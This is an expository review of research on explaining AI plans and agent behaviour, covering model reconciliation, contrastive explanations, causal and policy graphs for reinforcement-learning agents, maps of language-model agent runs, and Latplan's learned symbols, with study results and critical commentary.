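Sometimes a plan looks strange because the person has a wrong idea of what the robot can do. A second plan may not help much, since the person would misjudge that one too. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose correcting the person's model instead, using the smallest change that makes the robot's plan *optimal* in that model, meaning that no other plan is better.

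Their example is the Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. Its plan for moving a block is to pick up the block, tuck in the arm, drive and put the block down. Suppose the person doesn't know three things:

- Driving requires a tucked arm.
- Driving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to this person. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough, because that makes the robot's plan optimal in their model too. They don't need to hear about the torso.

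To state this precisely, let Γ turn a model into a list of single statements, such as "driving requires a tucked arm". *H* is the person's model, *M*′ is the model after the correction, and *π* is the robot's plan. The method chooses the correction that minimises

|Γ(*M*′) Δ Γ(*H*)|, subject to *C*(*π*, *M*′) = *C*min(*M*′).

The symbol Δ denotes the statements that are in only one of the two lists, so the first expression counts the changes. *C*(*π*, *M*′) is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and *C*min(*M*′) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Every change has to bring the person's model closer to the robot's.

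The smallest correction can stop working when the person learns more about the robot's model. If they find out that driving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, they will expect the robot to crouch as a separate step, and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation that holds up whatever else the person learns about the model. In this example, it includes both facts about the torso.

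To find the smallest correction, the program starts from the person's model and tries single changes, then larger combinations. For each candidate, it must solve a planning problem to find the optimal plan. With ten differences, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible models. Chakraborti and colleagues timed the search on four blocks-world problems, creating the person's model by randomly deleting parts of the action model.

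| Differences between the models | Fastest problem | Slowest problem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 seconds | 18.5 seconds |
| 5 | 6.0 seconds | 110.2 seconds |
| 7 | 7.3 seconds | 606.8 seconds |
| 10 | 48.4 seconds | 6,849.9 seconds |

The slowest search took almost two hours, but the explanations were short. In the main comparison, two or three changes were enough in blocks world when the models differed in ten places. In a logistics domain with five differences, the person needed to hear four or all five. The researchers also tried replacing the search for the optimal plan with quicker checks. In two logistics problems, this cut the time from nearly 100 seconds to 36, but the program then gave three changes where five were necessary.

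### Testing the corrections on people

The method assumes that the robot has an accurate copy of the person's model and that the person can always find an optimal plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up with the same main title, tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its commander outside has a map from before the disaster. Rubble may have blocked some paths, and others may have opened.

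In one experiment, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve had to convince the commander that each route was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the smallest correction the method would give. Some participants also compared the cost of other routes, which the method leaves out.

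In a second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal or merely workable. They won 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they asked for. The people who asked for explanations answered correctly in the large majority of cases. But everyone could ask for one, so there was no comparison group to show how much difference the explanations made.

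The robot could also avoid explaining itself by taking a route that was already optimal on the commander's old map. These routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes, which needed an average of 2.5 map changes to explain. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, even though there was nothing on their map to correct. They may have been unable to see that the route was optimal, or they may have wanted to be sure before risking 20 points. Either way, the assumption that people are perfect planners doesn't hold.

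### Shorter answers and less trust in long ones

A contrastive answer doesn't always need a second plan. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies belief-desire-intention agents, which choose actions from a hand-written tree of goals and ways to achieve them. In the paper's example, an agent that wants coffee can go to the kitchen with a staff card, use the machine in a colleague's office or buy coffee at a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen.

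The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, had its own card, could get hold of a staff card, and preferred its own card to a colleague's. Ann, the colleague with the coffee machine, was not in her office, and the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop. If the question is why it took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the program drops whatever the two options have in common, such as the decision to go to the kitchen. The answer is then only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

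Winikoff tested such answers with descriptions of three scenarios for a pancake-making robot and three for a search-and-rescue drone. Each participant saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or no explanations. He analysed responses from 104 people after excluding 57 who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complex. The systems in his scenarios were behaving sensibly, so the loss of confidence was unwarranted, but it might have been useful with a faulty system.

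He also asked everyone which kind of explanation they preferred. They favoured the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Badly chosen foils may partly explain the mixed results. In one pancake scenario, the contrastive answer explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know.

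### Asking in ordinary language

Users can avoid a badly chosen foil by stating their own, but menus make this awkward. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) compared a menu with a language model that accepts questions in the user's own words. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, translates the question into a formal one, a separate algorithm computes the answer, and the model puts that answer into ordinary English.

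The answers concern conflicts between goals. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but doesn't have time for both dinner and the match. Those two goals form a *minimal unsolvable subset*, because they can't both be achieved but each can be achieved without the other. This conflict answers the question "Why can't I cook dinner?" A *minimal correction set* is a smallest set of goals to give up so that the rest become possible, which here means either dinner or the match. The planner can use these sets to answer "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

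In the study, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a much busier afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 such conflicts. Each goal was worth points, and the best possible total was 27. The 65 people with the menu averaged 20.5 points and the 66 with the language model averaged 20.8, which is not a significant difference. Those with the language model found the explanations more helpful. They also asked half as many questions, an average of 11.4 compared with 22.8, partly because the system could split one question, such as "Can I enforce any other goals?", into many formal ones.

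Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the translated questions by hand and found that 91 were correct. They didn't measure whether the English answers faithfully summarised what the algorithm had computed. This is a weak point, because the language model can misreport a correct result and the user sees only the model's version. This error can't occur with the menu, because fixed templates produce the wording.

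### What the user and the planner have to share

Krarup and colleagues require the user and the planner to share a vocabulary, including the names of the actions, facts and objects. A user can't directly ask why pallet 1 took so long to get from shelf 3 to shelf 6, because their model has no way to limit the time between two actions. The user can approximate the question with a series of constraints on when each action happens, but has to think of those constraints. A language model makes it easier to phrase a question, but the planner still can't reason about anything that its own model leaves out.

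The model also has to be correct. VAL checks each new plan against the original model, not against the warehouse. If the drive from shelf 6 to shelf 1 takes ten minutes instead of the four in the model, the times for both plans will be wrong, and the program may favour the slower one. Model reconciliation has a similar problem because every correction moves the person towards the robot's model. If the robot is wrong and the person is right, the method will replace a true belief with a false one.

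Questions can help people find such mistakes. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling in which users at first asked mostly about the model, to check that it was right, and then about individual decisions once they trusted it. These users could question the model because people had written one. An agent that learns by trial and error may have no list of preconditions and effects, in which case someone has to build a model of the agent or its world before anyone can add a constraint to it.

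## A causal graph for a StarCraft II agent

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. An agent can learn to play it through *reinforcement learning*, by trying actions and adjusting its policy to earn more reward. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) wanted to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions about such an agent in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Their agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn which actions earn reward without learning a model of what those actions do. The researchers therefore drew a causal graph of the game by hand and fitted equations to it while the agent trained.

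### One equation for each variable and action

They call the result an *action influence model*. Each node of the graph is a variable, such as the number of workers. Each arrow carries the name of an action and shows that one variable affects another when the agent takes that action. Their reduced version of the game has nine variables and four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a marine and attack. Barracks produce marines, and the number of supply depots limits how many marines a player can have. One path through the graph looks like this:

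```
workers --(build supply depot)--> supply depots
supply depots --(train marine)--> army units
army units --(attack)--> enemy units and buildings destroyed
```

The variables at the end of the path stand for the reward.

A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The number of army units *A* depends on the number of supply depots *S* and barracks *B*, but only when the agent trains a marine. In the simplest version, the equation is linear:

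*A* = *a* + *b* × *S* + *c* × *B*.

During training, the program saves each action and the states before and after it. It then estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the records in which the agent trained a marine. With nine variables and four actions, there are at most 36 such equations. The program learns only the numbers in these equations from the data, since people chose the graph's arrows.

To answer "why did the agent build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. If the path is long, it keeps the first and last arrows and drops the middle.

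### Why a supply depot and not barracks?

To answer a "why not?" question, the program compares the current state with one in which the action the user asked about would have been better. In the paper's example, the agent has just built a supply depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks.

| Variable | Actual state | State that favours barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
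| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Army units | 22 | 22 |
| Enemy units destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of supply depots differs, so the explanation is about supply depots. The program prints that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The printed explanation leaves out the values 1 and 3, which are the most informative part of the comparison.

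It is also unclear where the 3 comes from. By the paper's definition, variables before the alternative action keep their current values, and the equations simulate those after it. But the path from barracks runs through army units to enemy losses and doesn't include supply depots. Madumal and colleagues say only that the explanation needs the optimal or maximum value of that variable at that moment. One could test the explanation by giving the agent three supply depots and seeing whether it then builds barracks, but they don't report such a test.

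They tested instead whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. The program uses each equation to calculate how much an action would change a variable, then predicts that the agent will choose the action with the largest change. With linear equations, the prediction was right 94.7% of the time in the reduced StarCraft game, but only 56.9% of the time in BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot with 14 variables. The robot's actions are continuous, and a model with a separate equation for each action can't handle those well. The paper doesn't say how often the StarCraft agent took each of its four actions, so we can't tell how 94.7% compares with always guessing the most common one.

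### What 120 people learned from the graph

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them into four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing. Those who received explanations could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action, and the causal groups saw a written answer beside the relevant part of the graph. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none.

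| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | |

The simpler causal graph also beat the list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed graph wasn't significantly better than no explanation, nor significantly worse than the simple graph. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations barely did better. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the mean was 10.90 for the simple graph (about five and a half correct predictions out of eight) and 8.47 for no explanation (just over four).

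Trust in the agent didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that it may not be a trustworthy player. Participants also didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher with the causal graph, even though they made better predictions.

These predictions are better evidence than the satisfaction ratings in many studies of explanations, but they may partly reflect knowledge of the game rather than of the agent. People learn from the graph how StarCraft works, and somebody who knows that marines require barracks can better guess what any sensible player will do. Another group could have learned the same rules without any explanation of the agent, to separate the two effects.

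### Explaining the game or the agent

The same four researchers acknowledge this problem in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They write that the equations describe the environment, not the policy, and so explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The neural network that picks the actions never uses the graph, so Puiutta and Veith class the original method as post-hoc in their survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

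The follow-up adds a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent's choices. The tree picks an action through a series of tests, such as whether the agent has more than two barracks. To answer a "why not?" question, the program changes the tested values slightly until the tree picks the other action. It keeps only variables that are also on that action's causal path.

In one example, the agent again builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has three barracks and, according to the tree, would have built more if it had 1.99. No player can have 1.99 barracks, but the number at least comes from a model of the agent's choices. The answer now depends on the number of barracks instead of the number of supply depots. The two examples don't contradict each other, because they start from different states, but they show how much an explanation can depend on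 the model behind it.

The tree predicted the agent's actions better in all six test environments. The middle column gives the best result from three types of equation.

| Environment | Variables / actions | Equations | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 / 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
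| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| Reduced StarCraft | 9 / 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The follow-up also adds the *distal action*, a later action that the current one makes possible. The researchers added it because the 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour they had collected from 30 people often included what the agent would do next. A second neural network predicts the later action, so an explanation might be that the agent trains a marine to enable an attack.

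In a study with 90 people, each participant saw three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal graph | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the causal graph only in the building task. In that task, participants chose their own next action to help the agent instead of predicting the agent's. The large gain therefore shows that the explanations helped people work with the agent, which is useful but not quite the same as understanding it. The original causal explanations did less well than in the first study. They were significantly better than no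 explanation only in the fighting scenario, and only on one of two statistical tests.

### Nine variables and the full game

The researchers drew the graphs by hand here too, and they concede that this may become infeasible in larger domains. The full game is much larger. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) describes an interface for learning agents with about 300 basic actions, which take 13 types of argument, such as a point on the screen. A player may control hundreds of units and usually sees only the parts of the map near them. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the combinations of action, units and target give about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with 18 in Atari games. An average game lasts about 15,000 steps.

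The number of possible states is less of a problem, because one equation can cover any number of them. But nobody could fit a separate equation for each of 10²⁶ actions. Someone would have to group the actions into categories such as "build a supply depot", and the explanation would leave out where the agent put the depot and which worker it sent. Neural networks have played the full game for years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two top players in test matches in December 2018.

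### Learning the arrows from data

Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 lists only five that use causal models of this kind to explain an agent's actions. The two by Madumal and colleagues use a hand-drawn graph, and the other three learn one.

One of the three comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023). The program draws an arrow from a variable or action before a step to a variable after it if the first still helps to predict the second once all the other inputs are known. It then learns how strongly each arrow matters under each action, so it doesn't need to split the data by action.

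The researchers tried this on a StarCraft II mini-game in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible. The game's interface supplies hundreds of variables, too many for the method, so they used only six: workers, marines, barracks, supply depots, money and time. The program correctly found that the agent needs supply depots both to build barracks and to support more marines. When the researchers skipped the search for arrows and relied on the learned strengths alone, they got false links, such as supply depots increasing naturally with time.

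The program also missed the important link between workers and money. More workers bring in more money, but the graph has no arrow between the two because the agent hadn't tried building enough workers to reveal it. In this experiment the agent learned from games simulated by the causal model, so its training probably lacked the same link. Yu and colleagues argue that using one model for training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful. This improves on a graph that has no connection to the agent, but the policy is still separate from the graph and doesn't use it to choose actions.

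Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object to putting actions on the arrows at all. In a strategy game, attacking units can always damage the enemy's base, so an arrow for this tells a viewer little that they couldn't see by watching. Their graphs connect strategic variables, mostly the numbers of each type of unit, in a small research game called MicroRTS. Experts choose the variables. For each pair, the program fits a model *f* that predicts the change in one variable from the value of the other and the values *x* of the rest. The estimated effect is

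*τ* = *f*(1, *x*) − *f*(0, *x*),

where, for a numerical variable, 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign.

This assumes the list includes every relevant variable. If something outside the list affects two variables on it, the program may draw a false arrow between them. The researchers therefore add elapsed time to the list, because many things change together as a game goes on.

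The choice of threshold also affects which arrows stay in the graph. In one example, the standard setting removes the arrow from the enemy's barracks to its heavy units, although barracks produce those units. A stricter setting removes the arrows between the player's own heavy and ranged units. Elsewhere in the paper, those arrows illustrate a trade-off in the agent's strategy.

Zhang and colleagues predicted the agent's actions with 86.0% accuracy in a reduced MicroRTS with 14 variables, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In CartPole, which has four variables, the tree did better, with 94.1% against 91.4%. These tests include only situations where the graph has an arrow leading to the action, so they don't show how accurate the method is in other situations.

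They also asked eight experienced players to predict what would happen in the game. All eight answers were correct with the causal graph, compared with four of eight when the players could look at earlier states and a ranking of important variables. The researchers call this evidence exploratory. One sample question was which type of unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. A player might be able to read the answer directly from the graph's arrows.

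The paper presents its graphs as surrogates that should match the agent's behaviour, not as a record of its internal reasoning. *CausalPlan* (2025), a method for teams of language-model agents, comes closer to modelling the choice of action because its graph has arrows from the current state and the previous action to the next action.

### Finding the variables

Learning the arrows saves some work, but with both Yu and colleagues' method and Zhang and colleagues', a person must still choose the variables. Zhang and colleagues add that graphs with hundreds of variables remain difficult to learn and display.

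Other systems learn their own variables from raw input. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) gives the example of Dreamer, which turns sensory data into a compact state and uses it to predict the results of actions. The parts of that state need not have any causal meaning or make sense to a human. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis by Sergei Volodin, who learned a sparse causal graph over variables extracted from high-dimensional observations. They say the graph helps people understand the environment but gives no insight into the agent's behaviour.

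## Policy graphs: from grid worlds to software agents

A policy graph describes the agent's own behavior, unlike the hand-drawn causal graph for StarCraft II. A program can build a policy graph by observing the agent and counting its actions, without access to the agent's network or reward.

### Counting what the agent does

Much of the recent work uses Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it with a dish and deliver it. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

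Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2024), in *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents’ behaviour*, present a software library that builds policy graphs in three steps:

1. A person chooses the predicates, such as what the agent is holding and whether the soup is ready.
2. The program works out the predicates for every recorded state. States with the same values share a node.
3. The program counts which actions the agent took at each node and which node came next.

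Let *N*(*s*) be the number of times the agent acted at node *s*, *N*(*s*, *a*) the number of times it chose action *a* there, and *N*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) the number of times that action led to node *s*′. The probabilities on the graph are

*P*(*a* | *s*) = *N*(*s*, *a*) / *N*(*s*) and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *N*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) / *N*(*s*, *a*).

If the agent acts 200 times at the node "holding a dish, facing a pot of finished soup" and interacts with the pot 180 of those times, the graph gives that action a probability of 90%.

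To answer "What will you do when the soup is ready?", the program pools the counts from every node where the soup is ready. For "When do you move left?", it lists the nodes where moving left is the most common action. For "Why didn't you move left?", it finds similar nodes where the agent usually moves left and lists the predicates that differ. These differences are only correlated with the action, so the agent may have responded to something else that tends to change at the same time.

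### Grouping states automatically

The program can also decide which facts matter in which situations. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of yes-or-no features and group the states by the action the agent takes. They then split the groups using the agent's value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. The importance of a feature within a group is

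*I* = (*q*₀ − *q*₁) × √(*p*₀*p*₁),

where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the average values of the states in which the feature is false and true, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of such states. The program splits on the most important feature, recalculates, and stops when no feature in any group has an importance above a set threshold. The groups become the nodes of an *abstract policy graph*.

They tested this on PrereqWorld, a simulated factory in which making one item can require others and usually uses them up. In one example with eight items, the target is item 1, which requires items 2 and 3. A single node covers all 32 unfinished states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, because the agent makes item 1 next whatever else it has.

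In versions with 32,768 states, the program used transitions from only 10% of the unfinished states and was still right over 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered. Across versions with 32 to 1,073,741,824 states, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items.

These were favourable conditions. The features were already meaningful facts, and the policies came from value iteration, which calculates the value of every state, instead of from a neural network. The program also received half as many transitions as there were unfinished states. In the largest version, this meant that a small graph was built from about 268 million transitions.

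A small graph can also be hard to read. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) group up to 500 recorded steps with a decision tree and label each node with phrases supplied by the user, such as "high up on the left slope". They showed 163 people a frame from Mountain Car, in which a car must roll back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. Participants had to find the matching node and then, once they knew the right one, predict the next action.

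| Graph shown | Found the right node | Predicted the next action |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3% |
| Topin and Veloso's method, without labels | 3% | 28% |
| An older method, with pictures on the nodes | 42% | 47% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, with labels in words | 78% | 87% |

The methods differ in both grouping and labelling, so the study can't separate their effects. The labels probably account for much of the difference, since it is hard to match a picture of a car to a node that has only a number.

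### Adding goals to the graph

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain an agent's action by its goal rather than by the situation in which it acted. If someone asks a cook why she put a pot on the hob, "to make pasta" is a better answer than "because it was full of water and the hob was free".

A person first guesses what the agent wants. Each such *desire* consists of a condition and an action, such as having soup in front of the delivery counter and interacting with it. The agent's *intention* to fulfil desire *d* at node *s* is the probability that it will get to a suitable node and take the action:

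*I*<sub>d</sub>(*s*) = Σ *P*(path) × *P*(*a*<sub>d</sub> | last node of the path).

The sum covers all paths from *s* to a node where the agent can fulfil the desire, excluding paths that fulfil it earlier. The program computes the sum backward from those nodes. It reports an intention only if the probability reaches a *commitment threshold* that the user sets. A higher threshold gives fewer but safer explanations.

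In one state, the agent has a dish and is facing a finished pot, and the graph gives it a 0.82 probability of delivering soup. To show how the agent would do this, the program lists four actions, which are easy to follow: interact, right, down, interact. Its explanation of why the agent interacts with the pot still needs translating into plain language: doing so has a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01 in the intention to deliver soup.

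Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested three desires: delivering soup, starting to cook and adding more onions. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent in a divided kitchen had at least one intention 77% of the time, and the expected rate of fulfilment was 91%. In a cramped kitchen with one pot, agents that specialised in delivery had an intention only 15% of the time, so these desires could not explain most of their behaviour. The fulfilment rates are calculated from the graph's own probabilities, so they are only as reliable as the graph.

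The gaps can be informative. In one game, an agent had no intention for about 80 steps. Both pots contained soup, but its partner kept passing onions over the counter instead of a dish. Later, while holding soup, the agent repeatedly tried to interact with an onion on the counter, a situation that never occurred in the recorded games.

### Letting the graph play

Researchers can test a policy graph by using it to control a *surrogate agent*. The surrogate finds the node for the current state and picks an action using the graph's probabilities. If the state is new, it uses a similar node, or acts at random if there is none. A score much lower than the original agent's suggests that the graph leaves out something the original agent relied on.

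Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built graphs with four sets of predicates. The basic set covers what the agent is holding, the state of the pots and the next move towards each useful object. The other three add what the partner is holding, where the partner is, or both. The table shows how the score changes when the surrogate replaces the original agent.

| Kitchen and partner | Original score | Basic set | Plus partner's item | Plus partner's position | Plus both |
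|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped, trained partner | 387.87 | −5% | −4% | −2% | −1% |
| Cramped, imitator of human players | 251.26 | −24% | −14% | −10% | −3% |
| Divided, trained partner | 395.01 | −5% | −4% | −3% | −5% |
| Divided, imitator of human players | 107.99 | −100% | −100% | +1% | +8% |

Under the paper's formula, a negative difference would mean that the surrogate outscored the original agent, but the signs appear to be reversed. Two of the negative differences are equal in size to the original agent's entire score, and those two surrogates are much more likely to have scored zero than exactly double.

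In the last row, the surrogate fails completely until the graph includes the partner's position, so an explanation based on either of the smaller graphs would have left out essential information. The 8% gain is also a reason for caution, because a surrogate that plays better than the original may be following a different policy.

Even an equal score doesn't prove the graph is faithful, since two agents can succeed in different ways. Liu and colleagues instead measure *fidelity*, the share of steps at which the graph and the agent choose the same action. This is a more direct test, though it weights unimportant and decisive steps equally.

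### Too many nodes or too few

Adding predicates usually improved the surrogates, but every yes-or-no predicate doubles the number of possible nodes. Twenty predicates allow 1,048,576 nodes. A recording of 100,000 steps would cover fewer than 10% of them, even if every step reached a new node.

The Overcooked graphs have the same problem. In a kitchen with one pot, the basic set of predicates allows 155,520 combinations and the largest set allows 6,220,800. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recorded 1,500 games of up to 400 steps for each graph, or at most 600,000 steps. The graphs work only because many combinations are impossible in any particular kitchen and a competent agent visits a small fraction of the rest. Rarely visited nodes still give poor estimates. If an agent chooses an action 80% of the time, there is a 41% chance that it will choose it on all of its first four visits, and the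 graph will then show the choice as certain.

With too few predicates, the graph merges states that the agent treats differently. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of an agent at a traffic light that always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red picks left, down or right at random. Suppose the light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. If the only predicate is "the light is red", yellow and green share a node, and the graph shows the agent going up from that node 9% of the time, although it always does so on green and never on yellow.

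If the only predicate is "the light is green", the surrogate gets as much reward as the original, although the graph is wrong about what the agent does on yellow and red. Yet this graph looks worse than the one that misses green when they are compared by *entropy*, a standard measure of how uncertain the next action is, because green is so rare that it hardly affects the average.

Liu and colleagues make the compromise explicit. Their program chooses the level of detail that minimises

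*V* + *H* + *λn*,

where *V* is the error in the graph's estimates of future reward, *H* is the average entropy of the action at each node, *n* is the number of nodes and *λ* is the penalty for each one. Someone still has to choose *λ*. The same is true of methods that need no hand-written predicates. In *Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2024), which groups states to speed up learning rather than to explain it, a setting called the temperature determines the number of groups, though a network can learn to adjust it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave chess and environments with image input to future work.

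### Maps of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model works through text, files and software tools, so its states don't come with a short list of predicates. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that explanation methods designed for single predictions are poorly suited to such agents, whose early mistakes can affect many later steps. In *TRACEGRAPH*, Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply graphs to these agents by combining the runs of several models on the same task.

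The data consists of 7,329 recorded runs by five models on 427 tasks, including web searches, command-line work and fixing bugs in real software. The program, TraceGraph, uses hand-written rules to describe each step with a set of keys: the tool, the type of action and command, any files involved, whether the step came early or late, and signs such as an error or a passed test in the output. The keys don't include the model's written reasoning, so the graph doesn't depend on whether that reasoning is faithful.

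The similarity of two steps is the total weight of the keys they share divided by the total weight of the keys that either has. Rare keys weigh more, so sharing a particular file counts for more than sharing a generic "read". The program links two steps if each is among the other's six nearest neighbours, so the links represent similarity, unlike the arrows of an ordinary policy graph. Each node of the final map is a group of steps that stays connected if any one step is removed, and each run appears as a path across the map. The maps average 16.1 nodes.

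Two annotators judged 85% of pairs from the same node to be similar, compared with 40% of pairs from different nodes, so the nodes reflect similarity, but only roughly.

The program adds the results of the runs only at this point. It scores each node by comparing its average outcome with the average for the task, then spreads these scores to neighbouring nodes. It labels nodes in the top quarter of the positive scores *productive cores* and those in the lowest quarter of the negative scores *traps*. The annotators classed 36% of the traps they checked as exploration rather than mistakes.

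On the bug-fixing tasks in the SWE-bench benchmark, the share of runs that entered a trap and later reached a core was 11 percentage points higher among successful runs than among failed ones. But the program uses the outcomes to define cores and traps, so some association with success is built in. Nian and colleagues caution that the map describes where successful and failed runs went and does not predict the outcomes of new runs.

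They also tested whether the traps could help agents recover. Three other models attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks, and a detector looked for steps that resembled known traps. When it found one, the researchers saved the state and continued from it in three ways: with no change, with a higher temperature (which makes a language model's output more varied), or with a note telling the model to reread the evidence and make one small change. These are the shares of tasks solved:

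| Model | Cases | No change | Higher temperature | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 214 | 29.4% | 30.8% | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 196 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 206 | 44.7% | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| All three | 616 | 40.4% | 43.5% | 42.9% |
| All three, on the 96 tasks they had in common | 288 | 41.0% | 44.8% | 43.8% |

At the higher temperature, 19 more of the 616 cases were solved (p = 0.016, one-sided). The overall gain from the note was not significant (p = 0.064), and the note sometimes did harm. In one Django task, it led GLM-5.1 to focus on the immediate example and break three previously passing tests.

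The most successful change overall used the graph only to decide when to raise the temperature. Every continuation started from a detected trap, so the experiment doesn't show whether raising it at an ordinary step would have helped just as much.

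## Latplan: learning the symbols from pictures

People chose the facts in nearly all the plans and graphs described so far. Latplan, which Asai and Fukunaga (2017) introduced in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, instead learns facts from pictures and passes them to a planner.

Latplan trains on pairs of pictures that show a puzzle before and after a move. One of these puzzles is the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one empty space. Nobody tells the program what the move was, or even that the pictures contain tiles.

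### From pictures to a plan

Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) describe the most developed version in a longer paper with the same main title. It works like this:

1. An *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its input, squeezes each picture into a string of bits and rebuilds the picture from them.
2. A second network compares the bits before and after each move and assigns the move an action number.
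3. The program works out which bits each action requires, switches on and switches off.
4. It writes the actions to a PDDL file, where each bit is a fact with a name such as `z16`.
5. The user supplies one picture of the start and one of the goal. The autoencoder turns both into bits, and an ordinary planner, Fast Downward, looks for a plan.
6. The second half of the autoencoder turns the bits for each state in the plan back into a picture.

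Suppose a move changes a four-bit code from 1001 to 1010. The simplest version of Latplan turns this pair into an action of its own:

```
(:action a17
  :precondition (and (z0) (not (z1)) (not (z2)) (z3))
  :effect (and (z2) (not (z3))))
```

This action works in only one state, so the simplest version needs a pair of pictures for every possible move, and the 8-puzzle has 967,680 moves. Given the full set, the program solved one of the hardest 8-puzzles in the minimum 31 moves, but it couldn't have used a move it had never seen.

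The 2021 version generalises by giving each action the same effect wherever it occurs. To predict a bit after an action, the network calculates a score

*l*′ = *m*(*z*) + *e*,

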